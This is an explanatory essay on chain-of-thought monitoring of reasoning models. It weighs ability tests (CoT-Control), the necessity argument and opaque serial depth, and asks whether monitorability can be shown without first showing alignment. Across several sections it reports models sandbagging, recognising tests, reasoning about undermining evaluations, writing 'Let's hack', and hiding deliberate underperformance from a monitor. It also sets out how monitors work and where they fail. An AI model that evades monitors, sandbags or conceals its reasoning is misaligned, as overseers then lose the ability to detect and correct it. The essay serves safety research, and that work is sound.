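# Can monitorability be established without first establishing alignment?

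## Background: reading a model's reasoning, and the question of what must be proved first

Chain-of-thought monitoring means overseeing an AI model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. Developers of the most advanced models use it because they cannot yet guarantee that a model has the aims they intended. To find out whether the monitoring works, they have to test it on the same models whose aims are in doubt. This raises the question of whether a developer can show that monitoring works without first showing that the model has good values.

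### Reasoning models and their monitors

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text one small piece (a token) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out its working (sub-goals, calculations, false starts) before it gives an answer or takes an action such as running a command. That working is called its chain of thought, or CoT. The further training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the patterns that produced well-scored results.

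Training normally scores only a model's result, not its chain of thought (CoT). *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) presents this as a large part of why the CoT is worth reading. Training rewards a model for keeping signs of bad intent out of its answers but puts no such direct pressure on the CoT, which may therefore still contain them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares the CoT to a private workspace and reports that monitoring it worked substantially better than monitoring actions and outputs alone in almost every setting tested.

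A CoT monitor is a person or program that reads a model's CoT and flags signs of harmful behaviour. The developer can then block the flagged action, replace it with a safer one or investigate it. The monitor is usually another AI model, and according to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), companies, governments and outside testers such as METR already use monitors of this kind. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a layered system at OpenAI. Lightweight classifiers first screen the model's internal activity and pass on whatever looks suspicious, plus a random 5% of the rest. An AI reviewer then checks the recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for deception or unauthorised actions. If it finds something, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code in isolation to check. Frontier reinforcement learning runs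 and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, skip the classifiers because of the classifiers' sensitivity and go straight to the reviewer.

Chat users often don't see the CoT itself. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, rank the evidence by its distance from the computation: the network's internal activity, the raw CoT, a summary the provider releases in its place, and the explanation written for the user. Each step away from the computation can remove hesitations and self-corrections, or add coherence that the original lacked.

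### Monitorability, faithfulness, legibility and alignment

Take a small firm whose bookkeeper keeps a working notebook beside the ledger, and an auditor who comes in to read both.

Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell, from the evidence available, whether a model is doing something harmful. In the firm, it is how well the auditor can tell from the notebook and ledger whether the bookkeeper is stealing. Either a sharper auditor or a fuller notebook raises it, which is why OpenAI calls monitorability a two-sided property. *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026), a primer from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), uses the word more broadly to cover honest mistakes too.

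Faithfulness is the degree to which the CoT reports the reasoning that produced the answer. Suppose a bookkeeper enters a taxi fare under travel out of habit, then writes down a paragraph of tax law as the reason. The explanation is unfaithful, but it doesn't hinder an auditor looking for theft. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) likewise treats irrelevant reasoning in a model's CoT as harmless, as long as the model cannot reason about something dangerous without the monitor catching it.

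Faithfulness and monitorability also call for different measurements. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures faithfulness by showing a predictor the model's answer and CoT on one question, then checking whether the CoT helps the predictor predict the model's answer to an altered version of the question. It measures monitorability by testing whether a monitor that reads only the CoT can detect the influence of an intervention that changed the model's answer.

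Li and colleagues give a case in which a model's stated reasoning may have helped produce its answer, yet monitors that read the reasoning still misjudged the model's work. They had a model analyse code for security flaws, then interfered with the internal activity associated with one of its stated reasoning steps. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, against 5 to 11 for random interference, which is some evidence that the stated reasoning influenced the answer. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses. The jurors saw the code, the CoT, the model's answer and a reference answer, but gave the right grade only 42% of the time. Always giving the most common grade would have scored 53%. The causal evidence is weak, at the edge of statistical significance, and the jury was grading competence rather than looking for bad intent. Still, the jury failed despite having all the relevant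 text, while two human graders agreed with each other moderately well. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions that must all hold, and lists a weak monitor among the possible failures.

Legibility is whether a reader can follow the CoT. A legible CoT can still leave out important reasoning. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, therefore score legibility separately from coverage, which is whether the CoT contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the same answer. All five models they tested scored above 95% on both measures on hard problems that the models had solved correctly. They note that a CoT can score well on legibility even when the reasoning is confused or gives the reader no information about the final answer.

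Finally, a model is aligned if it has the aims and values that its developers intend. In the example of the firm, alignment corresponds to the bookkeeper's honesty, and the state of the notebook does not show whether the bookkeeper is honest.

| | Monitorable | Not monitorable |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | An honest bookkeeper with clear notes. A model fixes a bug, and its CoT shows how. | An honest bookkeeper with a private shorthand. A model fixes a bug, and nobody can follow its CoT. |
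| Misaligned | A thief who notes every transfer. A model writes that it will cheat, then cheats. | A thief whose notebook looks ordinary. A model cheats after a harmless-looking CoT, or none. |

Real models come close to both of the mixed cases. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their CoTs while misbehaving. In the opposite corner, Emmons and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, occasionally switched to Chinese in its CoT whatever language the user had written in. There was no harm in what it was doing, which was solving test problems, but a reader without Chinese could not have checked. (A translator would cure that case, so it is a mild one.)

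A single model can also improve on one property and get worse on the other. *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, in Financial Express, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised about half as many higher-severity misalignment flags as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, but that its CoT was harder to monitor. But if the flags came partly from reading the CoT, a less readable model would raise fewer of them even if its aims were no better. So alignment and monitorability are logically independent, but evidence about one can be hard to separate from evidence about the other.

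### What a model can do, what it tends to do, and what happens under attack

A capability test measures what a model can do. For monitoring, the relevant capabilities include completing a dangerous task without writing out the reasoning, and changing what the CoT shows. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) relays a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Much of the later dispute is about whether the model tried, because a failure is evidence against a capability only if it did, and the tester sees only the failure.

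A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines propensities as systematic tendencies in behaviour and formally distinguishes them from capabilities. More capability does not make success less likely, but a tendency can be too weak or too strong for the task. For example, a model with too little aversion to risk is reckless, and one with too much is unable to act.

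*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) separates tendency from ability by giving a model two tools that do the same job, one safe and one harmful, with an explicit warning against the harmful one. The safe tool then returns errors while pressure to finish the task increases. OpenAI's o4-mini chose the harmful tool in 15.8% of cases when the tool's name made the harm obvious, and in 59.3% when the name sounded harmless, although the warning stayed the same. A measured tendency therefore depends on the circumstances of the test as well as on the model, and anyone who expects it to hold in other circumstances has to argue for that.

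In a red-team evaluation, people or models actively try to make a safeguard fail. Emmons and colleagues say their own scores measure default monitorability, meaning how readable a model is when nothing pushes it to be less readable, and cannot replace stress-testing against a deliberately evasive model. Korbak and colleagues say that most of the risk may lie in cases where a human attacker or a misaligned model is trying to get past the monitor, which is a reason to want both kinds of test. But when the model under test plays the attacker, a red-team evaluation is partly a capability test too, and the developer learns little from it unless the model makes a real attempt.

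For the auditor, these are the questions of whether the bookkeeper could write the notebook in code, whether the bookkeeper usually writes things down, and whether someone hired to cheat the firm would get caught.

### The puzzle

The difficulty can now be put as an argument in five steps.

1. A developer wants to monitor a model because nobody has shown that the model is aligned.
2. Before relying on the monitor, the developer needs evidence that it would catch this model doing something harmful.
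3. The evidence comes from tests in which the model takes part, and the results depend on what the model does in them.
4. A misaligned model that recognised a test, and stood to gain from a misleading result, might behave differently in the test than in use.
5. The results therefore support the monitor only if the developer can rule out such a model, and ruling it out looks like part of showing that the model is aligned.

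"Alignment is not solved," according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and few people in the field would dispute this. The institute gives it as the reason for treating oversight as critical. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, adds that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

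The distortion in the fourth step could run in either direction. If a developer tests whether a model can hide its reasoning, a low score is reassuring, but the model could get one by sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Schulz considers this a possibly critical weakness in any safety argument that relies on such a test. If the developer tests whether the monitor catches bad behaviour, a high score is reassuring, but the model could get one by being candid only when it recognises a test. There is some evidence that current models do this sort of thing. Financial Express reported that OpenAI's tests of Astra found examples of sandbagging and of reasoning about how to undermine an assessment, and that in some cases the model wrote much less reasoning after researchers told it they were monitoring its CoT. The cases the researchers noticed don't show how many they missed.

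The fifth step is the least secure. The tests would be unreliable if the model were uncooperative, meaning that it was misaligned and would distort a test if it saw an advantage in doing so. Many misaligned models may not be like that. The ones that wrote "Let's hack" were misaligned, and their CoTs revealed it. Ruling out an uncooperative model could take much less work than showing that a model has good values, or it could require nearly all the same evidence.

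### Two senses of "establish"

The answer also depends on what counts as establishing monitorability. Under a strict standard, it requires proof that holds for any possible model. Testing can't provide that, because for any finite set of tests there is a possible model that behaves well in all of them and badly afterwards. The same is true of alignment, so by this standard a developer can establish neither by testing, and the question of which comes first hardly arises.

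In the more practical sense, a developer establishes monitorability by gaining enough confidence in the monitor for a particular deployment, given the model, its use and the other safeguards in place. How much confidence is enough depends on the stakes. Korbak and colleagues observe that a monitor's accuracy alone does not determine whether it will prevent harm, since even one that raises many false alarms can be useful where having the model try again is easy. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from an industry body, recommends CoT monitoring as one layer among several, partly because it will miss harms that require no complex reasoning. OpenAI relies on monitoring even less for Astra's public release. The model's system card (the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a model), as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, describes the model's underlying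 alignment as the main protection against harm from misalignment, adds that "There is no substitute for this", and presents monitoring as useful chiefly for the visibility it gives. A developer who relied mainly on the monitor in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given use, would need far stronger evidence that it works.

The current disagreement is over this practical sense, and there are four views. The first is that tests of ability are enough, because a model that cannot control what its CoT shows cannot hide much there, whatever its aims. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presents that limitation as reassuring. The second, the necessity argument, is that a model must write down its reasoning to complete hard tasks, so dangerous plans will leave readable traces. The third is the sceptics' reply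 that an uncooperative model can invalidate the tests behind either argument, and that a good result means little until someone has ruled out such a model. The fourth is that how openly a model reasons depends partly on its disposition, including its propensity to think out loud when it could have reasoned silently. On this view, some of the evidence for monitorability is already evidence about the model's character.

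## The view that tests of ability are enough

On one view, a developer can establish monitorability without knowing the model's aims. If a bookkeeper cannot keep a false notebook, however hard they try, the firm can audit them without knowing whether they are honest. A developer makes the same kind of argument, called an inability argument, when they claim that a model is safe in some respect because it cannot do the harmful thing, whatever it wants. The relevant ability here is CoT controllability, which is how well a model can change what its CoT shows when told to.

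### The argument in full

1. A model that reasons its way to a harmful act will, by default, write down enough of that reasoning for a monitor to notice.
2. A misaligned model that wants to escape the monitor must therefore change what its CoT shows, by leaving the incriminating part out or putting something innocent in its place.
3. It can do this only if it has the ability to control its CoT.
4. A developer can measure that ability by telling the model to control its CoT and giving it as much help as possible.
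5. The model fails even then.
6. So the monitor will work on this model whether or not the model is aligned.

The argument deals only with deliberate disguise. A model that writes very little by default, or that habitually leaves things out, could escape a monitor without any control over its CoT. OpenAI, which made the case for reassurance in March 2026, accepted that low controllability does not guarantee high monitorability, since training that directly rewarded or penalised the CoT could also reduce monitorability. But a developer can check a model's default habits with ordinary monitorability tests, and if the model can't control its CoT, it can't change its CoT for those tests either. An inability result is therefore attractive because it would also support the results of the other tests.

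### Why inability looks easier to show than good values

A tester can test a model's ability to disguise its reasoning by instructing it to do so. The model doesn't need to have bad aims or believe that anything is at stake, because an honest model can follow the instruction as well as a dishonest one can. A test of values is harder to set up because it has to present the model with a temptation that the model believes is real.

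OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example of this problem. Apollo Research, an outside firm that tests models for deception, had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days. At the highest reasoning setting, the model's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

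Values also have to hold up in situations nobody has tested, such as the first time a model has real power over its own oversight. An inability seems safer to extrapolate from tests than values are. If a model can't keep one word out of its chain of thought while answering an exam question, it would be surprising if it could do so while sabotaging a server.

A model that controls its CoT in a test certainly has the ability to do so, but a failure shows only that the model failed on that attempt, with the elicitation it was given. Elicitation means prompting or training a model so that a test shows the most it can do. An argument that a model lacks the ability is therefore only as strong as the elicitation behind it, and it also assumes that the model was not sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming.

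### What CoT-Control found

The main evidence for the argument comes from CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that OpenAI built with university researchers. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the CoT. The problems range from graduate-level science questions to repairs of real software. The instruction might be to write only in lowercase, to add a given word to every sentence, or to avoid a word that would naturally come up in solving the problem. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives the example of a genetics question that the model must reason about without using the word "chromosome". A model's score is the share of its CoTs that follow the instruction.

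Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* lists the 13 models as five from OpenAI, three of Anthropic's Claude models and five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most scored below 10%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored lowest, at 0.1%.

Business Standard reports a top score of 15.4% across the models tested, while The Decoder reports 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI says that no "current frontier model" exceeded 15.4%, and Nishimura-Gasparian (2026), in a research note for METR, attributes that score to GPT-5.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an older model, and the study also included two of its successors. Most likely, 36.1% was the highest score among all 13 models, 15.4% was the highest among those still current, and Business Standard omitted that qualification.

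A note by the LessWrong user abhayesian cites a score of 2.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of those successors. Control therefore fell steeply between the older model and this one, both from the same developer, while METR's figures show it rising at OpenAI, from 2.6% for GPT-5 to 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2. These scores don't appear to reflect a general law of how language models work, so any assurance from a low score applies only to the model tested.

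The study gives good evidence that the models did not simply misunderstand the instructions. When given the same kind of instruction about their final output, they complied between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time, according to The Decoder, with Sonnet 4.5 at 61.9%. Some models also noticed their own failures and kept failing. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR" (a logical operation), used it several times, wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already", and then used it four more times. Stronger models also discussed the instruction in the CoT even when it forbade them to mention it, which a monitor could easily spot.

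OpenAI also looked at what moves the score:

- **Length.** The longer a model reasoned, the less control it had.
- **Reinforcement learning.** One small open model's score dropped by more than a factor of ten over the course of this training.
- **Size.** Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control than smaller ones, though the effect tapered off.
- **Being told of monitoring.** This raised scores by up to four percentage points.
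- **Better prompts.** An automated search for prompts raised scores on the instructions it practised on, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

The effects of length and reinforcement learning were reassuring for developers in March 2026. They were training their models with more reinforcement learning and letting them reason for longer, and both were associated with less control. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at that point. It also said that it did not know why the scores were so low, or whether they would stay low in more capable models. This left a gap in the argument, because without knowing the cause, nobody could say what would have to change for controllability to rise.

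### How the premise weakened

Scores were much higher six months later, when OpenAI ran the question-answering part of CoT-Control on GPT-6 Astra. Because longer CoTs are harder to control, OpenAI compared models on CoTs of similar length. When a CoT ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction. UK AISI also tested Astra before its release, and OpenAI published the results in the same system card.

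| Model | CoTs that followed the instruction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | CoT-Control, overall |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.0% | CoT-Control, overall |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.4% | CoT-Control, overall |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | CoT-Control, at 10,000 characters |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.3% | CoT-Control, at 10,000 characters |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | CoT-Control, 750 to 1,250 tokens |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | CoT-Control, 750 to 1,250 tokens |
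| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | CoT-Control, 750 to 1,250 tokens |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | UK AISI's test |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93% | UK AISI's test |

Only rows with the same test are comparable. GPT-5.2 scores 15.4% or 0.2% depending on the length of the CoT (the figures for 10,000 characters, roughly 2,500 tokens, are from The Decoder). Sol scores 16.1% or 48% depending on who ran the test. Readers therefore learn little when a developer quotes a single number for controllability. Still, OpenAI and UK AISI both found a large jump from Sol to Astra, and it is hard to see how differences in method could produce that.

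The cause is also unsettled. In the model OpenAI studied for its March findings, reinforcement learning was associated with less control, but in Astra, control rose over the course of reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that its training put no significant direct pressure on the CoT, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture were not responsible. It found that control rose together with no-CoT capability, meaning what a model can do without writing down intermediate reasoning. In November, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and training data written by models can both increase controllability. More training is therefore no longer a reason to expect less control, a trend that had seemed to protect monitoring.

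UK AISI found that Astra controlled its reasoning significantly less well over longer stretches, as earlier models had. The institute's December 2026 report covers a kind of control closer to concealment, in which researchers told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press account of the report, recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep doing so when their reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The finding applies only to models explicitly told to do this, and the report has no data on how often models do anything similar in ordinary use.

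The length limit protects the monitor best on tasks that force a model to reason at length. Suppose a model has the same chance of slipping in every thousand tokens, and that each stretch is independent of the last. If it gets through one thousand tokens without slipping 60.9% of the time, it will get through ten thousand only about 0.7% of the time (0.609 to the tenth power), so a long secret plan would be very likely to leak. The protection may be weaker than this rough estimate suggests. Slips may not be independent, since a model that has started in a disguised style may continue in it. A misaligned model would also need to hide only the incriminating passages and could write everything else normally. And Astra tends to write shorter CoTs than Sol, so it less often reaches the lengths where control breaks down.

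### From failing when told to being unable

A model that scores close to zero when told to control its CoT may still be able to control it. Nishimura-Gasparian tested this by giving four open-weight models extra training on 240 examples of following instructions in the CoT. Their average score on CoT-Control, which used largely different instructions, rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. So little training is unlikely to have taught a new skill, and the METR note suggests that the ability was already latent in the models. abhayesian agrees, saying that the incapacity "looks fragile".

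A defender could fairly answer that 8.8% is still a poor score, and that no developer is likely to train a model for this on purpose. METR makes both points in its note, and adds that nobody had yet shown that the extra control made the models harder to monitor. But the experiment undermines the idea of a wide safety margin. If 240 examples can triple the score, a developer might do the same by accident, through some part of training that puts pressure on the reasoning.

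Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, traced the low scores partly to how the models begin their CoT. Two of the open-weight models they studied, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, begin nearly every CoT with the word "Okay". Without any instruction, they gave that word more than 99% of the probability at the start of their reasoning, and an instruction about the CoT hardly changed this. A model told to write its CoT entirely in capitals breaks the rule as soon as it writes "Okay". On four tasks where a single token can break the rule, about 98% of the failed responses broke it at the first token. The instruction did raise the probability of compliant openings, but not by enough for the models to use them.

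When the researchers helped these models past their usual opening and showed them examples of what was wanted, average compliance rose from 7.8% to 49.0% for Qwen and from 2.9% to 37.4% for OLMo. The inability argument requires a model to fail even with help, but both models often succeeded on these tasks when helped.

The unaided score may understate the control that matters, even though nobody will give this kind of help to a misaligned model at work inside a company. A model hiding a plan doesn't need to avoid its usual opening word. It can start with "Okay" like any other model and leave something out three paragraphs later, so the test may have measured a difficulty that a model doesn't face when it conceals something. Van Deventer and colleagues make this criticism of the existing benchmarks.

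A different doubt concerns motive. METR points out in its note that a model might be able to control its reasoning for its own purposes even if it doesn't do so when prompted. The bookkeeper, if told to write the notebook without the letter "e", would slip within a line or two, but could easily leave out a theft. Tests that rely on instructing the model can't rule this out. OpenAI acknowledges this limit, describing the ideal test as one on models that already pursue misaligned goals and its own tasks as a practical proxy.

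### From controlling words to hiding a plan

The defenders argue that leaving out one word looks much easier than inventing innocent reasoning to hide a guilty plan, so a model that can't do the first surely can't do the second. This works if the two tasks draw on the same ability. The bookkeeper example suggests that they might not, and there is now some evidence from models on the question.

Van Deventer and colleagues tested twelve models on eight instructions about how to write their reasoning. Six were to add something or change the style, such as numbering sentences or writing in Spanish. Two were to suppress something, either a particular word or the first person. They compared the tasks by rank correlation, which is 1 when the models rank in the same order on two tasks and −1 when the order is reversed. The adding and style tasks correlated with each other at 0.61 on average, and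 the two suppression tasks at 0.74. The average correlation between the two groups was −0.29, so models that were better at adding things or changing the style tended, if anything, to be slightly worse at suppression. An overall score for controllability therefore averages abilities that are not positively correlated, and suppression is surely the one closer to hiding a plan.

They then compared control with monitorability. In one test, a monitor had to work out from the CoT which physics theorems a model had used. Models with more control over adding and style were easier to monitor, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.74. Models that were better at suppression were harder to monitor, with correlations of −0.55 for leaving out a word and −0.37 for avoiding the first person. That fits the idea that suppression is what a developer should worry about. But the pattern did not hold across the other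 tests, and in one, every kind of control correlated with better monitorability. With only twelve models and several noisy tests, the correlations are descriptive at best, and no model in the experiment was trying to evade a monitor. The results are enough to show that a low overall score is not the same as a low ability to conceal.

Two of the CoTs in OpenAI's system card show how much the tasks can differ. In one, Astra was told to alternate capital and small letters throughout while solving a problem about decaying particles. It did so perfectly and solved the problem. The CoT looked strange, but anyone could still follow it, and Astra had hidden nothing. In the other, Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. That CoT would have given a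 monitor no information about the question. But a model can recall this kind of trivia without working anything out, so there was no reasoning to hide. In neither case did Astra work through a complicated plan while appearing to write about something else.

OpenAI also tested concealment directly. It told Astra and Sol to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge without being detected, and had a monitor check their CoT for signs of this. The monitor caught nearly 100% of Sol's deliberately wrong answers but less than 11% of Astra's. On this task, Astra, which had more control over its words, was also much better at hiding what it was doing, as expected from the proxy. But when the hidden task was a maths problem hard enough that Astra needed written reasoning to solve it, a monitor that saw both the CoT and the actions noticed every time. Astra's ability to hide what it was doing seems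 to have depended on whether it had to write its reasoning down, which depends on the task as much as on the model's control.

### What a failed ability test is good for

Defenders of ability tests can accept nearly all of this. OpenAI described CoT-Control from the start as a "canary eval". In their view, the test is meant to detect when the inability argument stops applying, and it did so with Astra. OpenAI had promised in March to publish controllability scores for its new frontier models, and Astra's score showed that the inability argument, though reasonable for GPT-5.5 Thinking, was no longer reasonable for the new model.

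This is a good reply, because a high score doesn't depend on the model's good faith. No model can follow an instruction that it is unable to follow, so a developer who sees Astra score 60.9% can believe the result without knowing anything about its aims. However, a model could still get a low score by sandbagging, and the test would then give no warning.

An early warning also has to come before the danger. Here, control over case and wording would have to improve before the ability to hide something dangerous, and if the two are separate abilities, they may not improve in that order. The record so far is mixed. The system card that reported Astra's leap in controllability also reported that Astra could hide deliberate underperformance from a monitor, so anyone waiting for a leap would have learned of both at the same time. The smaller rise from 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking to 16.1% for Sol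 could have been a warning one model earlier, but only for someone who had decided in advance what size of increase would count.

What a developer does after the alarm also matters. OpenAI is looking for the cause of the increase, to see whether future models can reverse it, and is studying other ways to monitor, such as reading a model's internal activity. It also says that it will not accept a further loss of monitorability beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations. Meanwhile, it released Astra, and said it was confident because Astra had respected safety and security restrictions more often than Sol in its alignment tests. With the inability argument weakened, OpenAI relied on evidence about the model's alignment, which that argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

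## The view that hard tasks force reasoning into the open

GPT-6 Astra could hide deliberate mistakes from a monitor, but when the hidden task was too hard for it to solve without written reasoning, the monitor caught it every time. According to the necessity argument, this is to be expected because some tasks are so long that a model has to write down part of its reasoning to complete them. If the most dangerous plans are among those tasks, they will leave traces that a monitor can read, whether or not the model is aligned.

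### Why long reasoning has to pass through written tokens

Nearly all the most advanced language models use a design called the Transformer. It turns each token of text into a long list of numbers and sends the list up through a stack of layers, each of which calculates a new list from the one below. The model uses the top layer's list to pick the next token. One trip up the stack is called a forward pass. Current frontier models have around 100 layers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*.

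The argument depends on the directions in which information can travel through this stack:

1. Each layer can do only a limited number of consecutive steps of calculation.
2. Results move only upwards. A layer can look up what the model calculated for earlier tokens, but only in the layers below it.
3. A chain of steps inside the network therefore ends at the top layer, however long the text is.
4. To continue the chain, the model has to bring a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom. It can do this only through the token it has just written, which it reads as input to the next forward pass.
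5. So if a task needs more consecutive steps than fit into one forward pass, some of the intermediate results must go through written tokens.

Suppose a model has 100 layers that can each do one step, and a task takes 1,000 steps that each need the result of the one before. The model needs at least ten forward passes, and it has to write down its intermediate results between them at least nine times. Real layers do more than one step each, but the same reasoning applies with larger numbers.

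The limit applies only to steps that have to happen one after another. A hundred clerks can add up a pile of receipts much faster than one can, because they can divide the pile. They can't divide up a game of chess, because nobody can choose move 30 before knowing move 29. In a single forward pass, a Transformer can do a vast amount of work in parallel but only a short chain of steps that depend on one another.

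### The externalized reasoning property

Korbak and colleagues state this view as the externalized reasoning property. They claim that once a task is hard enough, a Transformer can't do it without using its CoT as working memory, and that by default "humans can understand this chain of thought."

The first part follows from the design of the network, so it holds whether or not the model is aligned. A developer can also check the design without running the model, which avoids a problem with the rest of the evidence, that it comes from tests in which the model takes part. Prompting can't add layers to a network, whereas the failures behind the inability argument can disappear with better prompting or a little extra training.

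The second part of this view is that models first learn language by predicting an enormous amount of human writing, and tend to keep using words roughly as people do. Korbak and colleagues call this a natural language prior. They accept that a model could in principle give its tokens completely different meanings, which would defeat most attempts at monitoring, but they think current models don't.

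A monitor needs more than this property to be effective. The harm has to require long reasoning, and the model has to write down the part of that reasoning that reveals the harm. Korbak and colleagues think the first condition is likely to hold for many of the most severe risks, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control or sabotaging its developer's work, because these require planning ahead and avoiding detection. But they call this an open question, and they say explicitly that the property does not guarantee monitorability.

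### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure of how long a model's reasoning can be before some of it must appear in writing. It defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of computation that a model can run between readable steps. Counting layers gives only a rough answer, because "layer" has no exact meaning and one kind of layer can do more consecutive steps than another.

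They borrow the idea of a circuit from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require. A circuit breaks a calculation into gates. Each gate does one simple thing, such as adding two numbers, multiplying them, or applying a fixed function to a single number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Since many circuits can do the same calculation, the depth of a neural network is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function:

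depth = the minimum, over all allowed circuits, of the length of the longest path

"Allowed" excludes circuits vastly larger than the network. Otherwise, a table listing the answer to every possible input would count as a shallow circuit, and every network would have a low depth.

Opaque depth is the length of the longest path through the circuit from one point marked as readable, typically a token, to the next. Finding the shallowest possible circuit is usually infeasible, but any circuit that does the calculation gives an upper bound, because the shallowest one can't be deeper.

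Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds the results, and replaces any negative total with zero.

- **First hidden layer.** Each unit multiplies the single input by a weight (one step) and applies the zero rule (one step). All four units work at the same time, so the layer takes 2 steps.
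- **Second hidden layer.** Each unit multiplies four inputs by weights, all at once (one step). It adds the four products in pairs and then adds the two sums (two steps), and it applies the zero rule (one step). That makes 4 steps.
- **Output.** The network multiplies four numbers by weights (one step) and adds them up (two steps), which makes 3.

The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Width matters much less than the number of layers, because adding in pairs takes few steps even when there are many numbers. If both hidden layers were a thousand times wider, with 4,000 units each, every sum would take 12 steps instead of 2, and the total would rise only from 9 to 29.

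Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same method to calculate upper bounds on the depth of Gemma 3, a family of Google models that anyone can download. The smallest, with about 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), has a depth of at most 4,490. The largest, with 27 billion, has a depth of at most 11,662, which is only about 2.6 times the bound for the smallest. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps to the bound for the smallest model and 20 to the bound for the largest.

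More parameters do not necessarily mean more depth. The researchers also wrote a program that calculates a bound on depth in seconds, though its results are about 28% higher than those they worked out by hand. For a mixture-of-experts model, a kind of Transformer that uses only some of its parts for each token, the program gave a bound of 4,096. That model had 91 billion parameters, about 11 billion of them active at a time. For Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, the bound was 11,268.

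Some theory also supports connecting depth with danger. If widely believed conjectures hold, shallow circuits can't solve certain problems that an ordinary computer solves in reasonable time, including planning a series of decisions whose results are partly random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this to suggest that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single forward pass. But these results describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they don't establish whether one particular plan, of the size a real attack would need, fits into a depth of 10,000.

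### How depth grows in other designs

The low figures for Gemma depend on its design, which lets it continue a chain of reasoning only by writing. Other designs let a model pass results along without writing them as readable text.

A recurrent network carries an internal state from each token to the next, so a hidden chain of reasoning can run the whole length of the text. A latent-reasoning model goes further and feeds the list of numbers from its last layer back into its first, in place of a written token. Astral Codex Ten calls this inner language "neuralese" and notes that the science of reading it is still at an early stage.

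This appeals to developers because a token carries very little information. In the mixture-of-experts model above, each layer passes on 2,048 numbers, while a written token is a single choice from a vocabulary of 151,936, or about 17 bits.

In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the length of the list of numbers that each layer passes on, T is the number of tokens in the text, and C is the number of steps in the chain of thought. The growth rates come from Brown-Cohen and colleagues. The last column applies them to an imaginary model with L = 100, D = 4,096, T = 131,072 and C = 10,000. It leaves out constant factors, so its figures show only rough size.

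| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | Imaginary model |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with a readable CoT | L × (log T + log D) | 2,900 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D | 1.6 million |
| Latent-reasoning model | L × C × (log T + log D) | 29 million |
| Model with a lasting memory that nobody can read | No limit in terms of L, D and T | No limit |

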